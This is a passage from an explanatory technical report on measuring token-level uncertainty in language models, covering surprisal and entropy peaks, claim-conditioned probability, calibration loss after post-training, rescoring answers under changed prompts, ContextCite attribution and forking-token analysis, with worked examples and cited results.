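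Two differences probably explain why this is so much lower than the 0.71 for long factual answers. Obeso and colleagues scored only names, dates and similar items, so a peak on an ordinary word could not count as a false alarm, whereas the biographies' units included words such as "he" and "on". Llama also scored text written by ChatGPT, so its surprisal partly measured how ChatGPT's style differed from its own.

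### Peaks on correct words

Suppose a model writes this sentence in a painter's biography: "Meanwhile, astronomy fascinated her, and she moved to Łódź in 1974." She moved in 1976, but everything else in the sentence is true. The numbers below are invented and apply to whole words.

| Word | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) | What else could have come here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanwhile | 4.6 | 4.4 | Many other ways to open a sentence |
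| astronomy | 6.2 | 5.1 | Any other new topic |
| fascinated | 2.3 | 2.4 | "interested", "absorbed" and other wordings |
| Łódź | 5.0 | 2.8 | More common city names |
| 1974 | 0.5 | 0.9 | A few other years |

The only error, the wrong year, has the lowest surprisal. Subtracting the entropy from the surprisal removes the false alarms at "Meanwhile" and "fascinated". The one at "Łódź" remains, with a surprisal 2.2 nats above the entropy because the name is rare, and so does a smaller one at "astronomy". The surprisal of the wrong year is 0.4 nats below the entropy, and it still ranks last.

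The biographies show a similar pattern. Yeh and colleagues found errors in 9% of the first six words of a sentence, 25% of the middle and 36% of the last six. A sentence can usually start with any of several subjects, and the particular facts tend to come later, so the opening words can have high surprisal and few errors. Some uncertainty scores were also often high for named entities. Numbers were wrong 36.2% of the time, but names of people only 13.4%, because the prompts had asked about specific people.

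In written reasoning, uncertainty can peak at ordinary transition words instead of errors. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that a few transition words contributed most of the total entropy, while the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost none. When *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) flagged the most uncertain positions in two small reasoning models, the most frequent tokens included "the", "so", "but", "maybe" and "if". According to *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), high-entropy tokens tend to be connectors and decision points in both correct and incorrect reasoning, and low-entropy tokens tend to be the ends of words, code and parts of formulas. A wrong digit in a formula is therefore in text where entropy is usually low.

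Entropy can still narrow the search to a passage. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) averaged entropy over whole segments of reasoning and found that it rose around the point where the reasoning first went wrong, then stayed higher in the invalid segments that followed. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) also found higher uncertainty at the critical positions of common reasoning errors. Both results are averages, so a rise in entropy is a reason to read that passage closely, starting a little before the rise. It doesn't identify the wrong token, and entropy will also rise in many valid passages.

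### Weighting tokens by meaning

One response to false alarms is to give less weight to tokens that barely affect the meaning. TokenSAR, short for Shifting Attention to Relevance, removes each token in turn and measures how much the sentence's embedding changes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The token's surprisal is then multiplied by that change:

score = s × (1 − similarity of the sentence with and without the token)

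If removing "Meanwhile" changes the painter's sentence by 0.02, its score falls from 4.6 to 0.09. If removing either "Łódź" or "1974" changes the sentence by 0.15, their scores are 0.75 and 0.08. Weighting shrinks the irrelevant peak at "Meanwhile", but the correct city still scores about ten times as high as the wrong year, because weighting can't create a peak at an error that had little surprisal to begin with.

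In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) use claim-conditioned probability to separate uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about how to word it or which fact to mention next. Only uncertainty about the fact bears on whether the text is true. The method substitutes each likely alternative for the word in the text, and a smaller language model compares the two versions. An alternative that implies the original counts as the same claim, and one that contradicts it counts as a competing claim. The method ignores alternatives that do neither, because they would have begun a different claim.

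CCP = P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradicting meaning))

Suppose the model writes "painting" after "She studied", where the probabilities are 0.30 for "painting", 0.20 for "art", 0.10 for "acting", 0.25 for "in" and 0.15 for "at". If the smaller model classifies "art" as equivalent, the CCP of "painting" is 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83. Later, after "She graduated in", the probabilities are 0.50 for "1974", 0.45 for "1976" and 0.05 for "the". The CCP of "1974" is 0.50 / 0.95, or 0.53. "Painting" looks riskier than "1974" by plain probability. CCP reverses the order, which makes sense because only the year had a likely alternative that contradicted it.

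In the paper's example, a biography of Madonna gives the wrong number of Grammy awards. CCP highlights that number, while plain probability highlights a correct claim. Fadeeva and colleagues report that CCP clearly outperformed the baselines on biographies by seven models in four languages. On the ChatGPT biographies, however, CCP and surprisal both had an AUROC of 0.57. At its best threshold, CCP flagged essentially everything, and only 15% of the flags were correct.

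The difference may come from using one model to score another's text, a practice that Fadeeva and colleagues criticize. Llama's likely alternatives after each word were not the same as ChatGPT's. The units also differed, since Fadeeva and colleagues scored complete claims. Liang and colleagues likewise consider a single token too small to carry a meaning and a whole answer often too coarse for judging correctness.

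TokenSAR did better on the same biographies, with an AUROC of 0.67. Focus, the best method Yeh and colleagues tested, reached 0.78. It scores only keywords, raises the probability of rare words to offset their rarity, and passes some uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones that depend on them. Passing uncertainty forward helps with errors late in a sentence, but it can penalize correct words. At its best threshold, Focus caught 66% of the wrong units, and 38% of its flags were correct.

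Weighting tokens by meaning helps less for whole answers. In the TRACE experiments, TokenSAR had an average AUROC of 0.739, and MARS, which weights tokens by how much they contribute to the answer's meaning, had 0.754. Both beat surprisal averaged over tokens, at 0.719, but neither beat total surprisal. Adding TokenSAR to TRACE+ raised its AUROC only from 0.792 to 0.796, and adding MARS lowered it slightly.

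An analyst with a list of alternative tokens can apply the same idea by hand. If the likely alternatives at a peak would only have changed the wording or the subject, the peak is probably a false alarm. Checking the alternatives to numbers, dates and names that have no peak is also useful, because a token with a surprisal of only 0.4 nats can have an alternative with a probability of 0.3.

### Surprisal in the prompt

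A model can also make errors because it misinterprets the prompt, and the tokens in its answer may then all have high probability. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) tried to predict such errors before the model wrote anything. They used five datasets of idioms, metaphors and metonymy (using a word for something related to it, such as "glass" for the wine inside). Most of the tasks asked whether an expression was literal or figurative.

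Researchers computed four features from the probabilities of the prompt's tokens: surprisal, entropy, a version of surprisal with a penalty for diffuse distributions, and a measure of how much each token helps to predict the next. They then trained a small classifier on these features to predict whether the model would answer wrongly. With the larger models, it usually helped to measure the features only at the expression that might cause trouble instead of over the whole sentence, but this requires knowing in advance which expression that is.

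The results use F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught. The new features score much higher than simple baselines such as the prompt's average log probability, which often caught no errors on the larger models and so had an F1 of zero. But a rule that flags every prompt can also have a high F1, which can be calculated from the model's error rate alone. The table compares that rule with the features measured at the expression, using the more flexible of the two classifiers.

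| Model and task | Share of wrong answers | F1 of the prompt features | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, metonymy | 97.8% | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, idioms | 30.2% | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, metonymy | 46.0% | 48.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, idioms | 16.3% | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, metonymy | 37.7% | 40.4 | 54.8 |

The score for the smallest model is near-perfect because that model was nearly always wrong. For the larger models, only the idiom result for Llama-3.1-8B is better than flagging every prompt, and only slightly. The features could still contain useful information, because a classifier that flags fewer prompts can have a lower F1 even if its flags are correct more often. AUROC would measure how well the features rank the prompts, but Mi and colleagues report only F1 for error detection.

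If the prompt contains an idiom or another phrase with high surprisal, the analyst can investigate a single strange answer more directly by replacing the phrase with a plain paraphrase and running each version of the prompt several times. If the error mostly disappears with the paraphrase, the original phrase probably contributed to it, regardless of the surprisal in the answer.

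## Surprising outputs that the model found likely

An answer can be surprising even when none of its tokens was improbable. If a model names the wrong capital and every token of the name has a probability above 0.98, unlucky sampling can't explain the mistake, because resampling would nearly always produce the same name. The cause must be in the context, the model's training or the serving system. A serving fault like the one that produced the Thai greetings can make a wrong token look likely in the log, so the analyst should first rescore the answer on a trusted copy of the model. An earlier, less likely token may also have made everything after it almost certain. If neither explains the answer, the remaining possible causes are the prompt and the training.

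### Confident wrong answers

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that missing or false knowledge can't explain, because the same model answers the question correctly under another prompt. They used two standard sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and proceeded as follows:

1. Put each question to the model after three worked examples, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. Keep the questions that the model answers correctly all six times.
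2. Ask those questions again under a different prompt with one worked example. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob only needs to pass a test, and the text contains deliberate typing errors.
3. Keep the wrong greedy answers and measure their certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its margin over the runner-up, or semantic entropy.
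4. Count the wrong answers above a threshold chosen to separate right from wrong answers with as few mistakes as possible.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. Four examples follow, all from Natural Questions with the child's prompt.

| Model | Question | Original answer | Answer to the child | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, chat version | Who published the third Harry Potter book? | Scholastic Inc | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 |
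| Llama, chat version | What gas does concentrated hydrochloric acid give off? | hydrogen chloride | hydrogen gas | 0.98 |
| Gemma, chat version | Who played the mom on *Lost in Space*? | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 |
| Gemma, base version | What is the measure of the number of species in an area? | biodiversity | species richness | 0.31 |

The first two are real errors. The other two may not be, since Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake and "species richness" is the usual term for a count of species. The last row counted as "certain" at a probability of only 0.31 because the threshold was fitted to each model, and this base model's probabilities were generally lower. The rates are therefore rough, but answers like the first two clearly exist.

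*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured how often changing the prompt produces such errors. It added prompts that were more natural, such as ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt, models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times out of six. When told to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Under the natural prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors were above the certainty threshold. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, about 9% of the known answers became wrong and about 40% of those errors counted as certain, or roughly 4 confident errors per 100 known answers.

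Some of these errors may come from having one worked example instead of three, rather than from the new wording. But separate evidence suggests that the models had the right information. Adding a correction to the activations, computed from the difference between right and wrong answers, fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% on questions the models had never answered correctly.

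Rewording the prompt is a weaker check on a confident answer than it looks, because confident errors are more likely than other errors to recur. For the chat version of Mistral on TriviaQA, the confident errors under the child's prompt and the student's prompt overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of its errors of the same size. Checking the answer against a second model may work better. In *HACK*, pairs of models shared only 9% to 16% of their errors on questions whose answers both had learned.

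### Calibration after post-training

Confident errors are much more common in chat models than in their base models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the standard early reference, for the finding that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer, worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the base version was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

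Part of the reason may be that training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues. Scoring one point for a right answer and zero for anything else also rewards giving the most likely answer every time. Suppose the evidence supports three answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A model that samples them in those proportions scores 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345, on average, while a model that always gives the first one scores 0.40. Training on that score pushes the model's probability for the first answer toward 1, even though that answer is still wrong 60% of the time.

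*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent measurements. The researchers gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their chat versions. They measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Post-training also increased the number of right answers with confidence that high, so the last two columns show the share of all such answers that were wrong, calculated from the published counts.

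| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

At this level, a calibrated model should be wrong at most 5% of the time. The base models met that standard, but the chat models were wrong between a tenth and a quarter of the time. The chat models were also less accurate overall, by 8 to 11 percentage points, but this explains little of the difference. They made only 14% to 24% more errors in total, but 10 to 35 times as many confident errors.

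Repeated sampling didn't expose most of these errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question that a model had answered with a confident error, 68.4% of the chat models' errors kept recurring. Semantic entropy, which depends on disagreement between samples, had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but only 0.51 on the chat models, where 0.5 is chance.

The base and chat models compared above differed in both their weights and their prompts, because the base models got a few worked examples and the chat models got the chat template. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues also gave three chat models the base models' prompt.

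| Model | Base model | Chat model, base model's prompt | Chat model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues' counts don't really support their conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the effect. Without the template, about half of the additional confident errors remained in Mistral, a third in Qwen and only a seventh in Llama. The counts for Mistral and Qwen also differ from those for the same models in the main comparison, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Still, the table shows that the weights and the chat format both matter. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a related effect of format, in which chat models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

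Experiments that change the training give better evidence of its role. DPO widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and its standard form doesn't limit how large that gap can grow. Huang and colleagues limited the gap in Mistral-7B, which reduced confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics and tested it on competition problems. The model solved more problems after training, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), the final decision token had a probability extremely close to 1 in nearly all the sampled answers, whether the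 decision was right or wrong, both before and after reinforcement learning. The text before that token has usually settled the decision, so the token's probability is a poor measure of confidence in it.

These models are all far smaller than current frontier systems, whose calibration outsiders often can't measure because the services don't return token probabilities. For the models tested, a token probability of 0.99 after post-training is good evidence that the model will reliably write that token, but much weaker evidence that the resulting statement is true.

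### Scoring the same answer twice

To find out why a token was likely, the analyst can keep the answer fixed, change one condition and rescore it. If p₁ is the token's probability under the original conditions and p₂ its probability after the change, the log ratio is

ln p₁ − ln p₂

The log ratio equals the token's surprisal after the change minus its surprisal before. A log ratio of zero means the change did not affect the token's probability. A value of 0.69 means the token was twice as probable under the original conditions, and 4.6 means it was a hundred times as probable. By the chain rule, the log ratios of the tokens in a passage add up to the log ratio of the whole passage.

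Suppose a town library has a chatbot. Its system prompt gives the opening hours, asks for short and friendly answers, and includes the sentence "This month's reading theme is pirates." A visitor asks when the library closes, and the chatbot answers, "The library closes at six, captain." The analyst removes the sentence about pirates from the system prompt and rescores the same answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

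| Token | Full prompt (p₁) | Without the pirate sentence (p₂) | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| library | 0.90 | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| closes | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| at | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| six | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| , | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| captain | 0.85 | 0.0004 | 7.66 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

In the original trace, "captain" has a surprisal of only 0.16 nats, so a search for peaks would miss it, but its log ratio is high. The comma's log ratio is also high, because without the pirate theme the model would usually have ended the sentence after "six". The log ratios add up to 9.6, so the sentence about pirates made the whole answer about 15,000 times as probable. If the analyst removes the opening hours instead, "captain" might still have a probability of 0.84 while "six" drops from 0.95 to 0.20, a log ratio of 1.56, because different words in the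 answer depend on different parts of the prompt.

The log ratio should be read alongside the two probabilities. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, but it is still too improbable for the change to explain why it appeared. If an odd word occurs several times, the first occurrence is the one to examine, because the context of later ones already contains the word. The same program should compute both probabilities, since two programs can give different values for a rare token.

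### Finding the responsible part of a long prompt

Removing one sentence at a time takes one rescoring per sentence, which is expensive when the prompt contains whole documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random subsets instead:

1. Divide the context into sentences.
2. Draw a random selection of them, in which each sentence has an even chance of staying in.
3. Compute the probability of the fixed answer given only the selected sentences.
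4. Repeat with new selections.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the answer's probability from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The linear model predicts the log-odds because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Log-odds also make changes near certainty easier to see than a log ratio of probabilities does. When a token's probability goes from 0.99 to 0.999, the log ratio is only 0.009, but the log-odds rise by 2.3 because the combined probability of all the alternatives has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

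In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite estimated a weight for each sentence from 32 random selections of them. So few measurements ordinarily can't determine 98 weights, but usually only a few sentences matter to a given statement, so the fitting method prefers solutions in which most weights are zero. Here two sentences were mainly responsible, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The analyst can also score a single phrase of the answer while holding the earlier part of the answer fixed.

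A high ContextCite score means that a sentence in the context helped cause the model's statement, whether or not it supports that statement. If the model misread a sentence, ContextCite should therefore identify it, while a search for supporting evidence may find nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ContextCite to find text that an attacker had planted in the context to control the answer.

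Later methods need even less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing one piece at a time, partly by using a smaller model to do the scoring, though smaller models matched the original model's results less closely. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a method once, on many examples, to predict the effect of a removal from the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. The trained method can then be applied to a new answer without removing anything.

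With all these methods, removing text may leave an unnatural prompt. If the library's prompt continues with "On Sundays it closes two hours earlier", deleting the regular hours leaves that sentence with nothing to refer to, which alone may change the probabilities. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a placeholder could replace the removed text. For a short prompt, a realistic substitute is even better. If substituting "This month's reading theme is gardens" also removes "captain", the mention of pirates caused the word, and the analyst can rule out an effect of shortening the prompt.

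Causes can also interact. In the library example, removing the request for friendly answers might lower "captain" from 0.85 to 0.02, a log ratio of 3.75. Adding this to the 7.66 for the pirate sentence predicts 11.4 for removing both. But the request for friendly answers has little effect on "captain" once the pirate sentence is gone, so the actual figure might be only 8.0. If the prompt instead mentions pirates in two places, removing either mention alone may change almost nothing, and testing one sentence at a time would miss both. Random selections leave out both mentions about a quarter of the time, so they can reveal the effect, though a linear model will split it between the two.

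Rescoring also measures only the probability of the exact words in the recorded answer. Without the request for friendliness, "captain" may become unlikely because "matey" has become more likely instead. Generating a few new answers under the changed prompt will show whether the odd behavior is gone or only worded differently.

### Words that a mention makes likely

A sentence in the context can lead a model to produce an odd word just by mentioning it, even when the sentence is evidence against that word. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short Dutch stories written for experiments on human readers. In one story, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another. At the end, she "again" eats an apple the next morning, which makes sense only if she ate an apple before. The researchers measured the surprisal of "apple" in four versions of the story.

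| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Is the ending coherent? | Surprisal of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | Yes | Lowest |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | Yes | Second lowest |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | No | Second highest |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | No | Highest |

The last two endings are equally wrong, but "apple" was less surprising when the story had mentioned an apple, even one that Megan didn't eat. The models trained mainly on Dutch and the multilingual models showed the same order. People similarly read a wrong ending faster when an earlier phrase matches it, which psycholinguists call a coherence illusion. Surprisal was still higher in both incoherent versions than in the coherent ones, so the mention only partly hid the error.

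Takmaz and colleagues connect this to contextual entrainment, an effect found in earlier work on language models. Any token in the prompt becomes more probable later on, whether or not it is relevant. The results fit that simpler explanation, since only the last version of the story has no apple before the ending. An analyst can therefore search the whole context for the odd word and closely related words, including in examples, retrieved documents and prohibitions. An instruction such as "Do not talk like a pirate" could make "captain" more likely than it would be with no instruction, and rescoring the answer without the instruction would show whether it did.

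The story experiment uses minimal pairs, texts that differ in only one respect. Linguists have long used them to check whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) applies the idea to ratings. Katz ends the prompt just before the rating and measures the surprisal of every point on the scale, instead of letting the model write a number. The curve has a clear low point if the model strongly favors one rating and is flatter if several are plausible.

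This works well when the unexpected output is a single number. Suppose a model grades a good essay 2 out of 5, with a probability of 0.93 for "2", and the prompt contains a sample essay that was also graded 2. If changing the sample's grade to 4 moves most of the probability to "4", the model was largely copying the sample. A curve showing the probability of every grade on the scale reveals this shift, while the log ratio for "2" alone would not show where the probability went. Katz warns of surface-form competition here too, so the rating's format, including any space before it, has to match what the model would write.

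### Comparing a chat model with its base model

When no part of the prompt accounts for a likely but odd token, the analyst can run the same prompt through another model. Suppose a chat model puts a safety disclaimer in a cake recipe. If the disclaimer's first token has a probability of 0.92 under the chat model and 0.001 under the base model (invented numbers), the natural log ratio is 6.8, and post-training evidently made the disclaimer likely.

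*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the chat and base versions of Llama 2 on 1,000 questions. The chat model answered greedily, and each token of its answer was checked against the base model's ranking in the same context. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly matters of style, such as greetings, "However", disclaimers and refusals, while most facts came from tokens that the base model also ranked first. The differences shrank as the answer went on, since the base model could follow the style of the answer so far. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the analysis on three other pairs of models and found that the base and chat versions disagreed most where the base model was uncertain.

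Token ranks can hide how post-training changes a model's confidence. A wrong name might be the top choice in both models, with a probability of 0.35 in the base model and 0.99 in the chat model. The rank is unchanged, but the log ratio of 1.04 shows the increase in confidence. Because confidence can rise without a change in rank, Lin and colleagues could find that post-training changes few tokens while Huang and colleagues found that it multiplies confident errors.

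Reinforcement learning changes even fewer positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, and *The Imitation Game* (2026) found the same contrast using Lin and colleagues' categories.

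The team had the base model write solutions to competition problems, but used the more lightly changed version's token wherever the two models differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from about 8% to about 25%, the trained model's own level. At the positions that changed most, over 80% of the trained models' most likely tokens were already among the base model's top three. Training had mostly moved probability between tokens the base model already ranked highly, though in the more heavily changed version it sometimes overrode predictions to which the base model had given high probability.

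In a comparison between a base model and its chat version, a token may be improbable for the base model only because that model has seen little text in the chat template. Scoring the conversation as plain text as well can check for this. The comparison also requires both models to use the same tokenizer, which is usually true of a base model and its chat version but not of models from different companies.

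Even a clean comparison shows only that training made the token likely, not which training data was responsible. If the developer has published intermediate versions of the model, the analyst can at least identify the stage that raised the probability most. Suppose the disclaimer's first token has a probability of 0.001 in the base model, 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.90 after DPO and 0.92 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning contributes 6.4 of the total log ratio of 6.8, so the example responses used in that stage are the place to look. To find the examples responsible, the analyst would have to search that data for similar disclaimers and, to confirm their effect, train the model again without them.

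## Unlikely tokens and tokens that change the outcome

An analyst who knows why a token was likely or unlikely still doesn't know whether the final answer would have been different without it. To find out, the analyst can have the model continue many times from the same point and count the final answers. The outcome distribution is the share of continuations that end in each answer. A token is a forking token if replacing it with a probable alternative greatly changes that distribution.

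Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime, and the model answers, "Hmm, 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime." This is wrong, because 91 is 7 × 13. The last two columns of the table give the share of continuations that call 91 prime, starting just before and just after each token. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Share before | Share after |
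|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hmm | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| is (after "91") | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| or | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| prime | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

"Hmm" had the highest surprisal but did not affect the outcome. "Is" was the most probable token at its position, but it mattered because the main alternative was an equals sign, which would have led to "91 = 7 × 13". "Or" was unlikely, and it affected the outcome by ending the list of divisors before the model reached 7. "Prime" was almost certain and had very little effect.

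A token with a probability near 1 can never move the outcome distribution much. The share before a token is the average of the shares after every possible token, weighted by their probabilities. If the written token has probability p, then

share after − share before = (1 − p) × (share after this token − average share after the others)

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so the change cannot exceed 1 − p. This limit is one percentage point for "prime" and 92 points for "or", where the actual change was 45 points. A high surprisal therefore makes a large effect possible but is not evidence of one.

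### Forking Paths Analysis

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) presents a systematic search for forking tokens that needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

1. Have the model answer the question with greedy decoding. This answer is the base path.
2. At every position, list the candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them.
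3. For each candidate, keep the base path up to that position, add the candidate, and sample 30 continuations.
4. Have a second model extract the final answer from each continuation.
5. Calculate the outcome distribution for each candidate, then average over the candidates.

If o(t, w) is the outcome distribution after candidate w at position t, the outcome distribution for the position is

o(t) = Σ p(w | text before t) · o(t, w)

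For continuations drawn at random, o(t, w) is the share that end in each answer. The paper describes also weighting each continuation by its probability. Probable continuations are already drawn more often, so that weighting would count their probability twice and could let a few of the 30 dominate the result.

The 5% cutoff restricts the search to alternatives the model might well have written, so the method as published cannot assess an unlucky draw with a probability of 0.001. An analyst investigating an existing answer can use that answer as the base path and test every token in it, whatever its probability.

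Bigelow and colleagues look for forks in two ways. One is change-point detection, which measures how far o(t) has moved from the outcome distribution at the start, then fits straight lines to that distance over the course of the answer. A change point is a position where one line ends and another begins. They use a statistical model to compare explanations with and without change points, and accept that there is at least one if the data favor it by more than 9 to 1.

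Survival analysis also considers alternatives that the base path didn't take. The hazard h(t) is the total probability of the candidates at position t whose outcome distribution differs from that of the base path's token by more than a set threshold. Survival is the probability of getting through all the positions so far without drawing such a candidate:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

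The paper prints survival as 1 minus the product of the hazards, which appears to be a mistake for the product of 1 minus each hazard. With a hazard of 0.1 at each of two positions, survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The printed formula gives 0.99 and would rise as the text got longer, whereas the paper's own survival curves fall. Even a 5% hazard at each position reduces survival to 0.21 after 30 positions.

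### Forks in GPT-3.5

The 2024 experiments used a version of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Bigelow and colleagues analyzed 30 items from each of seven tasks, using about a million tokens per item. The survival column gives the average at the end of the answer.

| Task | Items with a change point | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up (CoinFlip) | 0% | 0.20 |
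| Joining the last letters of four names (LastLetter) | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice word problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Open-ended word problems (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story toward one of two endings (StoryCloze) | 7% | 0.27 |

The figure for LastLetter is high because the outcome often stayed uncertain until the model wrote its answer, which made the answer itself the change point.

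On CoinFlip, average survival was 0.20, even though the outcome was usually certain from the first token. The survival formula assumes that the text stays on the base path until it reaches a token that changes the outcome. A real sample often leaves the base path earlier, through a harmless change of wording, and never reaches the later tokens that could change the outcome. A survival of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of new answers would end differently. The number of change points also had almost no correlation with survival, so the two methods disagreed about which answers were unstable.

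Some forks were where a reader would expect them. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation whose result is 8.9 m/s², the correct answer, but then gave the result as 9.8. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The model may have given "9" a higher probability because 9.8 m/s² is the familiar acceleration of gravity on Earth. The surprisal of "9" was only 0.62 nats, so a search for surprisal peaks would have missed the token that made the answer wrong.

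Others were in less obvious places. In a word problem about electricity use, the outcome depended on whether an opening bracket or the word "by" followed "weekly consumption". After the bracket, the most common final answer was $3,528, and after "by" it was $504. The first is seven times the second, so the model may have multiplied by the days of the week only after the bracket. The correct answer, 21, was the most common outcome at the start but disappeared partway through.

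Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether change points were simply improbable tokens that had changed the outcome. They found only a slight positive correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point there, so change points tended to be at more probable tokens. The test has two weaknesses. The base path is greedy, so it never includes a token sampled in place of a more probable one. Also, a token's effect first appears in the outcome distribution at the next position, so the comparison may have matched some changes with the wrong token. For example, if "Mia" causes a change that the analysis places at the next token, "Sara", the change will seem to come from a nearly certain token.

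### How an early choice makes later tokens look certain

That name comes from the paper's clearest case, a HotpotQA question about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome for the first part of the base path. At token 34, the model had to name the actress and wrote "Mia". From there, nearly every continuation ended with the answer Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967.

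Greedy decoding chose "Mia", so "Mia" was the most probable token at that position, yet more of the continuations that started just before it ended in Robin Tunney. This can happen when several different tokens lead to the same answer. Suppose "Mia" has a probability of 0.35, "Robin" has 0.30, and other tokens that usually lead to Robin Tunney total 0.20 (invented numbers). Greedy decoding then picks "Mia", even though Robin Tunney is the more likely answer.

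Bigelow and colleagues compared three ordinary ways to measure confidence in this answer. Robin Tunney was the most common answer in 300 new samples from the start. When they added "Therefore, the answer is" to the end of the base path, the model gave Mia Sara a probability of nearly 100%. When they asked the model for its confidence as a percentage, the result was also close to 100%. They estimated that confidence was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

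The numbers differ because, once the model has written that the actress is Mia Sara, repeating her name is the obvious continuation, just as "malade" is after "mar". The probability of the name in the last sentence measures how consistently the model repeats what it has written. The model's earlier uncertainty is visible only at token 34.

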